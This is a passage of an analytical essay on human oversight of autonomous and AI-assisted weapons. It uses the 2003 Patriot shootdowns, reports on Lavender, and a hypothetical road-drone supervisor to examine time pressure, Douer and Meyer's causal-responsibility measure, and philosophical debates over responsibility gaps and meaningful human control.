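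The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the battery's identification query, had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler query that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover models from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them.

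The crew had a minute to decide, six times as long as the road supervisor gets. Their bigger problem was that they had almost no independent information. They queried the plane and got no reply, but the lack of a reply was already among the features Patriot used to classify a track as hostile, so they were counting the same evidence twice. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognizing false alarms. The Ministry of Defence adds that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

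The accounts leave the operating mode unclear. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, whereas Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the army's reliance on automatic mode. The British board of inquiry listed "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but it used the word to mean that the battery was working without proper links to its headquarters.

**The F/A-18.** After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

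On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery. The matching reports made everyone more confident. According to Central Command, the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. Neither the newspaper nor Hawley reports how many seconds the operators had to decide.

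Hawley tells the last part differently. He says radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. The director did not know, or forgot in the rush, that the batteries were in automatic mode and that the first available launcher would fire at once. The Patriot missile flew towards a target that did not exist, searched with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

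If Central Command's account is right, someone decided to fire based on two reports that were less independent than they seemed. On Hawley's account, nobody decided to fire, because the director had authority and gave an order but did not understand what it would do. A log of orders would hide this failure of competence, since it would show a clear human command a moment before the launch.

US investigators found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in perceived self-defence, within the rules and without negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause. In the F/A-18 case, an army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the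 missile after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unwarranted and a product of hindsight. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two F/A-18s for threats and shot one down. According to Task & Purpose, Navy investigators called the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", but said people at several levels could have prevented it.

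*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) goes furthest in tracing the 2003 failures to their origins. At a general's request, Hawley's team spent months in 2004 reading the inquiry files, interviewing people and watching crews train. They found that designers had automated functions without working out what remained for the operators to do, or whether anyone could do it. Tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. Units put inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines. Hawley concluded that the operators had largely done what the army had taught them.

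This fits the evidence better than Sharkey's brief use of the shootdowns to illustrate the effects of requiring fast vetoes. Speed mattered, but even with more time, the codes would still have been missing and the tactical director would still not have known what "ready" meant.

### Lavender and the pace of strikes in Iran

Approving a target, like leaving a veto unused, may involve little judgment. Lavender, which the Israeli army has used in Gaza, recommends people as targets, so it is a decision support system rather than an autonomous weapon. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers and reported that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. The army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said its systems were tools for analysts,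 who had to verify independently that each target was lawful.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later press reporting, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the strikes reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders had chosen to require.

If the 20-second account is accurate, the approving officers lacked both time and relevant information, because knowing that someone is male does not distinguish a fighter from a civilian. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to the UN expert group, which said that an operator who only presses a button by reflex to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment". If Kahn and colleagues are right, the officers may have been able to decide, but the commanders who set the required certainty had already made much of the decision for them.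 Neither account establishes what each officer opened and read before approving a particular strike, which an investigator would want to know.

The 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran has raised the same worry on a larger scale. According to Kahn and colleagues, American forces reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which fuses data and helps identify targets, to get information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took. Kahn and colleagues say such systems played a key part in the US attacks on thousands of Iranian targets in a short period.

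That figure covers a whole force, so one person's workload cannot be worked out from it. A thousand strikes in a day could mean ten decisions each for a hundred officers, or five hundred each for two. Staff may also have validated many of the targets long before the war. Earlier American use of Maven is more suggestive, because 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in 2003. But the software did part of the work, so each person did not necessarily make a hundred times as many judgments. To apply the time condition, an investigator has to count the nominations that reached a particular person.

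### The supervisor at 06:04

The road supervisor's desk received 30 nominations between 06:03 and 06:05. The rule allows 10 seconds to check each one, so checking all 30 in full would take 300 seconds, and the supervisor had 120. If the supervisor divided the time equally, each vehicle got four seconds, with no time left to find the next one on the screen. If they gave some vehicles the full 10 seconds, they could check about 12 and had to leave about 18 unchecked. If the nominations arrived evenly, two or three were open at any moment.

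So the time condition fails on the facts given, unless a proper check takes less than four seconds. But four seconds is an average. The lorry's nomination might have arrived in a lull and had the supervisor's full attention for 10 seconds. To rule this out, the investigator needs the exact times of the nominations just before and after it.

We do not know what the screen showed besides the nomination, or what would have happened to a supervisor who vetoed too freely. The supervisor caught four of the day's five wrong nominations, which is some evidence of competence. If those four came in quieter periods, the supervisor could probably recognize a civilian vehicle when there was time to look. Fatigue from a long watch is unlikely to explain missing the lorry, because the supervisor had been on duty for only four minutes. It is more likely that the supervisor had not yet had time to build up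 a picture of the situation.

The answer could also change if the control station let the supervisor suspend all attacks at once, as some might. If it did, and the supervisor realized that nominations were arriving too fast to check, carrying on was a decision to keep the drones attacking without proper checks. That decision is serious, but it is different from deciding that this lorry was a military vehicle.

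Without such a control, the supervisor did not decide to let the attack go ahead. The relevant choices were made by whoever set a 10-second window with no limit on how many nominations could arrive at once, and by whoever put one person in charge of them all.

### Training, fewer drones and better displays

Defenders of supervised weapons can accept all this and reply that it describes bad arrangements, which armies can improve by training supervisors better, giving each of them fewer systems to watch, or redesigning the screen. The West Point results give this reply some support, and so do the lower switching rates among people who were good at identifying aircraft.

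The Patriot record is less encouraging. After 2003 the army added incidents like the shootdowns to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script, and that routine personnel moves took people out of the job before they became fully proficient. He came to doubt that he knew what "adequately trained" meant for this kind of supervision. Training may have improved since he wrote in 2017, but he thought the underlying difficulty was that people are poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right.

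Assigning fewer drones to each supervisor would have allowed enough time to check the nominations at 06:04. Three supervisors sharing the burst equally would each have received a nomination every 12 seconds, just enough for a 10-second check. But over the whole day, each would see only one nomination about every 11 minutes and fewer than two wrong ones in 12 hours. Adding supervisors for the busiest two minutes leaves each of them with less to do for the rest of the watch, and attention suffers most when there is little to do. Shorter shifts would help with that but would require more hand-overs.

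Better displays can supply missing information if it comes from a source other than the classifier. A larger picture of the same box with the same label would add nothing. A feed of known civilian traffic might have saved the lorry, if the supervisor had time to read it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US advocacy report, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, so buyers should examine them before signing the contract.

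A more reliable remedy is to change what happens when the supervisor cannot keep up. The drones could hold back any nomination that the supervisor had not given 10 seconds of undivided attention, or attack only after the supervisor actively approved. Either change has a military disadvantage. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defence. Hawley says this in effect removed them from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission.

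He accepts that a high level of automation is clearly necessary when many missiles arrive at once, because people who insist on checking each one may be overwhelmed. A commander who selects automatic mode for that reason may be making a sound choice, but should record that choice as the commander's own, because the person at the screen will not be deciding which missiles to engage.

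## Measuring how much the supervisor changed

A supervisor who had a real chance to decide may still have made little difference. On the road watch, the supervisor stopped four attacks and let 196 go ahead that would also have gone ahead with nobody at the desk. Douer and Meyer (2018), two engineers at Tel Aviv University, propose a way to quantify a person's contribution to results like these in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They call this contribution causal responsibility and distinguish it from role responsibility, which is the duties assigned to that person. A supervisor may have the duty to stop every wrong attack and still contribute almost nothing to what happens.

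The method starts from an observer who knows everything the machine sensed, concluded and recommended. If the observer can then predict every outcome, the human changed nothing. If this knowledge doesn't help predict the outcomes, the human determined them all. Most cases fall in between.

### Entropy and the formula

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a result is before anyone knows it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 98 times in 100 has an entropy of only about 0.14 bits, because heads is nearly always the right guess. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. Entropy is calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible result by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adding up the products and reversing the sign.

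Douer and Meyer define the human's share as:

**Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)**

- Z is the action that finally takes place. On the road it is either an attack or no attack.
- H(Z) is the entropy of Z, the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who knows nothing about the particular vehicle.
- Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, such as a vehicle's heat and shape.
- Yₐ is the machine's analysis, the probability it assigns to each thing the object might be.
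- Yₛ is the action the machine selects.
- The vertical bar, which Douer and Meyer print as a slash, means "given". The top line is therefore the uncertainty about Z that remains once the observer knows everything the machine produced.

The result lies between 0, where the machine's output settles every outcome, and 1, where the outcomes are independent of that output.

### The share on the road

The drones classified 400 vehicles and attacked 196 of them, or 49 per cent. Because this is close to half, H(Z) is 1.00 bit to two decimal places.

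Now suppose the observer knows whether the system nominated each vehicle. Half the vehicles were not nominated, and none of those was attacked, so no uncertainty remains about them. The supervisor vetoed 2 per cent of the 200 nominated vehicles, which leaves 0.14 bits of uncertainty about each. The average over all 400 vehicles is 0.07 bits. Dividing 0.07 by 1.00 gives the supervisor a share of about 7 per cent.

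This calculation replaces the many machine variables with one, whether the system nominated the vehicle. Douer and Meyer make the same simplification for a weapon that classifies objects with a human in or on the loop, and shorten the formula to H(Z | Y) / H(Z), where Y is the machine's classification. Their model also lets the human order an attack on something the machine did not select. The shortened formula still works for the road supervisor, who cannot do this, because only a veto can make an outcome differ from the system's classification.

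The full formula could only lower the figure of 7 per cent. If the supervisor tended to veto vehicles that matched the target profile poorly, an observer who knew the match scores could have predicted some of the vetoes, and less uncertainty would remain.

The figure also depends heavily on which vehicles the investigator counts. If the data included only the 200 nominations, the supervisor's share would be 100 per cent, because the system's output would be "attack" every time and so could not explain why some attacks went ahead and others did not. Anyone who quotes a causal share should therefore state which vehicles they counted.

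### Four errors out of five

The same supervisor caught four of the day's five wrong nominations, or 80 per cent. This is consistent with the 7 per cent causal share, which covers the outcomes for all 400 vehicles, because the drones did most of the sorting into vehicles to attack and vehicles to leave alone. The 80 per cent covers only the five vehicles where the system was wrong.

To see how the two measures behave, imagine other supervisors on the same watch:

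| Supervisor | Causal share | Wrong nominations stopped, of 5 | Right nominations stopped, of 195 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual supervisor | 7% | 4 | 0 |
| Vetoes four nominations at random | 7% | 0.1 on average | 3.9 on average |
| Never vetoes | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for each nomination | about 62% | 2.5 on average | 97.5 on average |
| Makes no mistakes | 8% | 5 | 0 |

A supervisor who vetoes attacks on four vehicles at random gets the same causal share as one who picks out four civilian vehicles, because the formula doesn't take into account whether an attack was right. A supervisor who decides by tossing a coin gets by far the highest share. Douer and Meyer assume that the combined system has no internal noise, so any variation in the outcome that the machine's output doesn't explain counts as the human's contribution. If a mechanical fault had stopped four drones from firing,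 and the log recorded only "no attack", the supervisor would still get 7 per cent.

This objection is weaker against the use Douer and Meyer first had in mind, comparing designs before anyone builds them. For that use, they calculate the share for an ideally rational person, who overrides the machine only for good reason. But an investigator has the record of a real person and cannot assume that person's vetoes were sensible.

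The error count has its own weaknesses. A supervisor who vetoes everything catches every error, so the count is of little use unless we also know how many correct attacks the supervisor stopped. Five errors is also a small sample. A supervisor who catches only half of all errors in the long run would still catch at least four of the five on almost one watch in five. Finally, counting errors requires the investigator to establish what each vehicle really was, including those the drones destroyed, whereas the causal share needs only a log of nominations and attacks.

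The causal share better shows how far a supervisor shaped the overall pattern of attacks. On this watch even a perfect supervisor would have scored only 8 per cent, because there was so little to correct. The error count is a better measure of whether supervision protected anyone, and here it did, reducing wrong attacks from five to one. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), which deals with the European Union's AI law, contrasts checklists with tests of whether oversight is effective in a specific setting. A checklist would show that the road has a supervisor with a veto, but finding out how many errors the supervisor catches when 30 nominations arrive in two minutes would take a test with known errors.

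### What people do with a good machine

In their theoretical work, Douer and Meyer found that the human's share depends mainly on how well the person can tell targets from other things, compared with the machine. Under their assumptions, a rational human's share drops below 20 per cent once the machine's sensitivity is more than double the person's. They also found that, ignoring time pressure, a person who must approve attacks may have the same share as one who can only veto them. The formula therefore doesn't account for the fact that if the person falls asleep, an attack can go ahead under the veto arrangement but not when approval is required.

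*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments that tested whether real people behave as the model predicts. In the first, 60 students played quality inspectors in a factory. They saw rectangles of varying height and had to reject the defective ones, which tended to be taller. A red or green square showed the output of an automatic classifier. For half of the students, the heights of good and defective items overlapped more, which made the task harder. Each student did 100 trials with a classifier that was right 69 per cent of the time and 100 with one that was right 87 per cent of the time. The first 50 trials with each classifier were for learning.

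The theoretical share in the table is the share a student would have had by making the best use of all the information. The measured share comes from what the students did. Felt responsibility comes from their answers to questions about how much they had relied on the classifier and whether they could have managed without it.

| Student's ability | Classifier | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt responsibility, from 1 to 7 |
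|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Lower | More accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Higher | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Higher | More accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The second row matters most for supervised weapons. Students who were poor at the task and had a good classifier should nearly always have followed it. They overrated their own ability and overruled the classifier too often, so their larger share made the results worse than if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the coloured square.

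In the second experiment, 30 more students, all with the harder task, used two equally sensitive classifiers. One was set to raise far more false alarms, so that only about half of the items it flagged were defective. The model predicted that students would rely on this classifier much less, and that their share would be 73 per cent with it and 12 per cent with the other. The measured shares were 85 and 43 per cent, so the students' share with the good classifier was again much larger than predicted.

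Across the six combinations of student and classifier, the average measured share correlated strongly with the theoretical share (0.98), as did felt responsibility with the measured share (0.94). But each correlation was calculated from six averages. Further analysis showed that the students' sense of responsibility depended mainly on how good they thought the classifier was, and less on what they had contributed. So when a supervisor testifies that they felt in control of the watch, this may reflect their opinion of the drones more than their own part in the attacks.

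The students had up to 30 seconds for each item, learned immediately whether they were right, and faced no risk of killing anyone. The experiments support the model as a description of how people weigh a machine's advice in a simple task, but they are much weaker evidence about a supervisor with a 10-second veto.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes a method that avoids the problem of the coin-tosser by valuing decisions for the information they carry about the right answer. In one test, an AI's predictions carried about 65 per cent of the value that full information would have given. The decisions of people working alone carried about 15 per cent, and those of people who had seen the AI's predictions carried about 30 per cent. As with the weaker students, adding a human to a better machine lost much of the value of the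 machine's predictions. Random vetoes would score badly by this method, but the method requires knowing the right answers.

### Judging a single strike

The 7 per cent figure is an average over a watch, so it would be wrong to say that the supervisor was 7 per cent responsible for the lorry. Douer and Meyer (2023) state in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* that such a figure cannot be calculated for a single event, because nobody can work out the underlying probabilities from one outcome.

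Even the average assumes that conditions stay the same. If all four vetoes happened in quieter periods, the supervisor changed nothing during the burst at 06:04. Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, extend the approach to changing conditions. They warn of a "Responsibility Cliff" because a person's causal responsibility is sensitive to changes in their ability to detect targets, such as those caused by fatigue.

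Douer and Meyer propose two other measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the human. It compares the probabilities a rational person would assign based on the machine alone, on their own observation alone, and on both together. The closer the combined probability is to the one based on the machine alone, the lower the human's share.

In one example, a classifier reports a signal. That report alone would make a signal 72 per cent likely. The person's observation alone puts the chance at 1 per cent, and combining the two gives 8 per cent. The person's share of the information is 79 per cent. The person rejects the alert, but the alert was correct.

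The other measure is how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew. It compares the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best one available. Rejecting the alert led to a loss but still scores the full 1, because rejecting clearly had the higher expected value at 8 per cent.

Both measures would help the investigator assess the attack on the lorry if the investigator could find out what the supervisor saw. If the screen showed only the nomination, the supervisor added no information and their share is zero. If the supervisor also knew that 195 of every 200 nominations are right, letting the attack proceed was the better choice unless a wrong attack is more than 39 times as bad as wrongly stopping a right one. The formula cannot supply that ratio, so someone has to decide how bad it is to destroy a civilian lorry. Anyone who puts the ratio above 39 should not have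 let the drones attack on an unchecked nomination. Douer and Meyer leave time pressure to future work, so neither measure reflects the four seconds per vehicle that the supervisor had.

### From causal share to blame

A supervisor who agrees with the machine every time scores zero, whether they checked every nomination and found it right or checked none. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines a case where constant agreement was the best policy. In an Israeli cheese factory, an alert signals that a milk tank is empty, and the control-room operator starts an automatic cleaning cycle. About one alert in 4,000 is false, and cleaning a full tank ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. Checking the tank in person costs 750 shekels in lost production. Even when the operator suspects that the tank is full, it is empty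 more than 99 per cent of the time, so always obeying the alert costs the least.

An operator who does so has no causal responsibility under the formula. Douer and colleagues asked five employees about an imagined case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and spoiled a full tank. The control-room operator thought the imagined operator's responsibility was low, while the other four, including the chief financial officer, put it at or near the maximum. Douer and colleagues acknowledge that five answers are anecdotal, but warn that organizations may unfairly punish people who were right to trust a machine. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which sorts human-in-the-loop arrangements by type instead of measuring shares of responsibility, also warns against making the human a scapegoat.

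The managers' view had some merit, though, because the shift manager in the story had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and the operator could have called to ask. The calculation allowed only two choices, cleaning the tank or walking over to inspect it, so it left out the simple precaution the managers had in mind. A causal share reflects what a person did, so it can differ from blame, which often concerns what they could have done.

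*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines an agent as responsible for an outcome they could have prevented, which is closer to the managers' view. Under this definition, a supervisor with a usable veto may be responsible for the lorry even after letting all 200 attacks proceed. Moral blame also depends on what a person knew, as Faas, Uth and Sterz (2026) note for people who oversee drones. The causal share does not measure knowledge.

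A low share is still useful evidence against treating the supervisor as the person who decided the day's attacks. The other 93 per cent represents the system's output, which resulted from earlier decisions by the commander, the engineers and others, and the formula does not divide it among them. When jamming cuts the link, no supervisor can make an outcome differ from the system's nomination, so the human share is zero by definition. But the commander still chose the road, the hours and the profile, and judging those choices requires an account of control that does not depend on being able to intervene.

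## Who is responsible when no human has contact with the targeting

Once jamming cuts the link on the road, the supervisor can no longer stop an attack, so anyone responsible for later attacks is responsible because of something they did before then. The candidates are the commander, the engineers who built the classifier, and whoever configured the drones to keep operating without a link.

If the jamming had begun before 06:00 and lasted all day, with the same 200 nominations and nobody to veto them, the drones would have destroyed five civilian vehicles instead of one. Some philosophers think nobody could fairly be held responsible for those five.

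### The argument for a responsibility gap

According to Oimann's survey of the debate, *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (2023), Andreas Matthias first used the term "responsibility gap" for autonomous machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in 2007. Writing about machines that learn, Matthias argued that makers and operators can be held responsible for a machine only if they control it, and that they do not control it if they cannot predict what it will do. A learning machine comes to follow rules that nobody wrote, so its makers and operators can no longer predict its behavior.

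Sparrow asked who could be held responsible if an autonomous weapon killed people it should have spared. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose the wrong targets, and someone used it anyway. The commander ordered its use but could not control which targets it chose. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

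Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. To fight a war ethically, people must be able to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they could control and foresee.
3. Neither the makers nor the commander can control or foresee which targets an autonomous weapon will choose.
4. The weapon cannot be responsible, because it has no consciousness and is not a fit object of blame or punishment.

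If all four are true, nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths, and using the weapon is wrong. *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (Robillard, 2017) separates this gap argument from worries that the weapons might spread unchecked or that states might abuse them. Those worries depend on circumstances, whereas the gap argument would apply even to a careful army.

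Oimann narrows the argument by separating easy cases from hard ones. In an easy case, someone uses the weapon to commit a crime, for example by programming it to target civilians, and that person is responsible. In a hard case, the weapon causes harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. The destruction of the lorry is a hard case only if the investigator has ruled out carelessness by everyone involved.

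In the road case, the premise about control and foresight is the easiest to attack. If tests before the watch had shown the same error rate as the day itself, the commander could have expected the drones to hit about one civilian vehicle in every 40 attacks, even without knowing that they would hit this particular lorry. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in 200 attacks would be more than 99 per cent. We blame a driver who speeds past a school and hits a child, even though the driver could not have foreseen which child would step into the road.

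Matthias's worry applies more strongly to weapons that keep learning in the field. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* explains that most AI systems are static, meaning they learn from a fixed set of data before use. Developers can measure a static system's errors in advance. A system that keeps updating may behave differently from the version they tested, which makes their test results less useful. Nothing in the worked case suggests the road drones learn during the watch.

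### Four replies

Robillard himself replies that the weapon decides nothing. He argues that people who believe in the gap are incoherent when they say the machine makes real decisions but is not responsible for them. If it really decides, it is an agent and could answer for itself. Otherwise, its behaviour only carries out what people decided earlier, and those people are responsible. He therefore rejects the assumption behind the premise about control, that the weapon's choices come between human decisions and the harm.

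This is a good reason not to write "the drone decided" in an investigation report, but it does not show that any particular person meets the conditions for responsibility. A bridge can collapse in a way that no competent engineer would have foreseen, even though people designed and built every part of it. Similarly, people made all the decisions that led to the lorry's destruction without any of them deciding to destroy it.

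Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that the commander does have control. Superiors can be responsible for what their subordinates do without directing each movement, because what the subordinates do depends on the orders. In the road case, a narrower target profile or shorter operating hours might have saved the lorry, and keeping the drones on the ground certainly would have. This argument establishes that the commander has control, but it establishes less about blame. A commander also controls whether to launch a missile with a hidden defect, and we would not blame them for a defect they could not have discovered. To be blameworthy, the commander must have known about the errors or been at fault for not knowing.

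Marcus Schulzke proposed in 2013 that responsibility for an autonomous weapon is distributed along the chain of command. He denies that a person must control the whole outcome to be responsible, whereas the gap argument rules out each candidate because that person did not. The commander can answer for the profile, another officer for the setting that kept the drones attacking, and the engineers for what they told the army about the classifier.

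Schulzke's proposal suits the road case well, because the decisions were divided among several people. But it works only if someone made their part of the decision badly, because if all ten people took proper care, there is no blame to divide among them.

Oimann explains why the two sides misunderstand each other. She sorts writers by whether they think responsibility gaps exist, are a new moral problem, and can be solved. Some of the disagreement about whether gaps exist comes from confusing them with the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contributed that it is hard to say who was at fault. A "not given" entry in the table of decisions about the lorry marks an unknown name, which is not in itself a responsibility gap.

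Writers also disagree because they are asking about responsibility for different activities. Developing, producing, deploying and using a weapon are separate activities, and a person can be responsible for one without being responsible for the others. Someone who says that nobody is responsible for choosing the lorry may still agree that the commander is responsible for deploying the drones.

The replies do not resolve the case in which the engineers tested the classifier well, the commander kept civilian traffic off the road as far as possible, and the drones still mistook one unusual lorry for an army truck. Nobody is to blame for that mistake. Wars fought entirely by humans produce blameless mistakes too, for example when a soldier fires on a lorry that anyone would have taken for a military vehicle. But an investigator can ask whether the soldier's final judgment was reasonable, whereas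 an inquiry into the drone strike can assess only the human judgments made earlier. This is a real loss, although it falls well short of establishing Sparrow's conclusion that nobody can ever answer for what these weapons do.

### Two conditions for control without contact

Himmelreich's reply needs a standard for when a person who is out of contact is still in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's analysis of the control that makes people responsible for their everyday actions. On that analysis, a person controls an action if it comes from a process that is the person's own and that responds to reasons. A driver who swerves to avoid a child is in control, because she would not have swerved had the road been clear. If a seizure jerks her arm,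 she is not in control of that movement, because her arm would have jerked whether or not the child was there.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this to machines with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions can always be traced to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person has to understand what the system can do and recognize that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

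Neither condition requires anyone to be watching. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think presence is not enough for control anyway, because a person may have influence over only the less important parts of a process, or may know too little to influence it sensibly. The supervisor at 06:04 was in roughly that position.

**Tracking on the road.** The commander had reasons to destroy enemy military vehicles and spare everyone else, and the targets the drones nominated usually fitted those reasons. But the drones cannot respond to some facts that would matter to any decent commander. They would still attack an army truck if a family were standing beside it, if its crew were trying to surrender, or if a ceasefire had begun.

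Losing the link makes the system less responsive to human reasons, although the software stays the same. While the link works, a supervisor who learns of a ceasefire can veto the next attack. Jamming removes that possibility. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, which applies the theory of meaningful human control to cars, treats this responsiveness, called tracking, as a matter of degree. On that view, jamming reduces control by an amount that depends on what could change while the drones are out of contact. Twenty minutes without a link on a road closed to civilians might be tolerable, while eleven hours on a road that civilians also use would not be.

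An engineer may know exactly how the classifier fails without knowing which road the army will use it on, while the commander knows the road but may never have seen the test results. If nobody had both kinds of knowledge, nobody understood what the drones were likely to do there. An investigator can test this by asking the commander how often the drones nominate civilian vehicles and what they do when they lose the link. A commander who cannot answer was not the informed person that the tracing condition requires. The investigator should then find out whether anyone withheld the answers or the commander never asked.

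The two conditions are requirements for designing systems, and failing to meet one does not excuse anyone. A commander who knows that the drones cannot respond to a ceasefire, and still sends them out for twelve hours with no way to recall them, has knowingly given up control and is more blameworthy for it. Control does not make an attack acceptable either, since a drone built to terrorize civilians can reliably carry out its builder's intentions.

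### Accepting responsibility in advance

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that if an army expects to have trouble finding a responsible person afterwards, it could appoint one beforehand. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but think he overlooked that someone could volunteer. A person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for whatever the weapons do, even without any other causal connection to the harm. They compare this to a blank cheque, and see it as one of the burdens of holding a prestigious office.

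One response to the gap argument is to reject the premise that people can justly be responsible only for what they could control, and to base responsibility on consent instead. Whether this works depends on what "responsible" means, because accepting responsibility could have three different results.

Suppose a general signs for the road drones, and jamming leads to the destruction of the lorry. The general can take on a duty to compensate the owner, just as someone who guarantees a friend's loan can owe the bank money without having done anything wrong. The general can also take on a duty to explain, which means finding out what happened, telling the family and making changes. But signing does not make the general blameworthy if they did not choose the drones, could not have known about the fault and had no part in the launch, though we might admire them for taking on these duties.

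A general who signs without reading the test results is still to blame for carelessness. If people at headquarters relied on the signature as a sign that someone had checked, the general has also misled them. An investigator should therefore ask what the general did before signing, as well as whether the signature exists.

If one senior person has agreed to take responsibility for everything, an inquiry may stop with them and never reach an engineer who hid a bad test result. Accepting responsibility should make that person answerable without releasing anyone else.

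Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard's 2022 "moral gambit" comes closer to real blame. They want moral responsibility to be fair to the person who bears it, and they want that person to accept it as a judgment on their own character. They argue that, because these weapons are unpredictable, only someone who knowingly gambles can meet this standard. That person uses the weapon hoping it will behave as intended, and accepts responsibility for the unintended results too.

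Unlike the general with the blank cheque, a person who takes this gamble has put others in danger. They can deserve blame for the gamble itself, depending on how reasonable it was. Two commanders might send identical drones down identical roads with equal care, when only one road happens to have an unusual lorry on it. Only one commander then has a death to explain and a family to compensate, but it is hard to see why that commander would be a worse person than the other. Accepting responsibility for unpredictable results makes more sense as a promise to explain and repair than as an agreement in advance to be guilty.

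Not everyone will accept this separation. According to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility gaps and technology*, the argument over gaps depends partly on an older dispute about how much "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and indignation, matter to responsibility. A volunteer's signature can close the gap if being responsible mainly means owing people an answer, but not if it means being a fitting target of resentment. The first meaning is more useful to someone making arrangements before a strike, because an army can assign a duty to answer but cannot assign guilt.

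### The advance control directive

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests a way to make advance acceptance better informed. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would similarly write an advance control directive for the period when an autonomous system is out of contact and nobody can intervene. The road drones under jamming are the kind of system she means. She argues that if a particular use of such a weapon is justified, it should have a directive that states the justification and lets others examine it, but she does not argue that armies should use these weapons.

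The preparation matters more than the signature. The commander works with lawyers, technical experts, simulation specialists, decision scientists and people with operational experience. They build a digital copy of the battlefield and watch how the system behaves in it. They slow down events that happen too fast to follow, so that they can go through each decision, and speed up long uneventful periods so that nobody loses concentration. They then settle what the system may and may not do in each situation, and what should trigger a change. Before deployment, they check that the system has received the orders and interprets them properly.

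On the road, the team could run the two-minute burst of 30 nominations at a tenth of its real speed, which would take 20 minutes and leave 40 seconds for each vehicle. At that pace, the team could review all 200 of a day's nominations in under two and a quarter hours by skipping the empty time between them. If the simulated traffic included lorries like the one destroyed at 06:04, the commander would probably see the drones attack some of them, and could narrow the profile or refuse to launch.

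The written directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out and the legal duties that apply. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and specify which functions the manufacturer is responsible for and which the commander has authorized. For the road, the most important entry would cover what the drones do if the link fails. The commander might allow them to finish an attack that has already passed the supervisor's 10-second window, and then order them to fly home.

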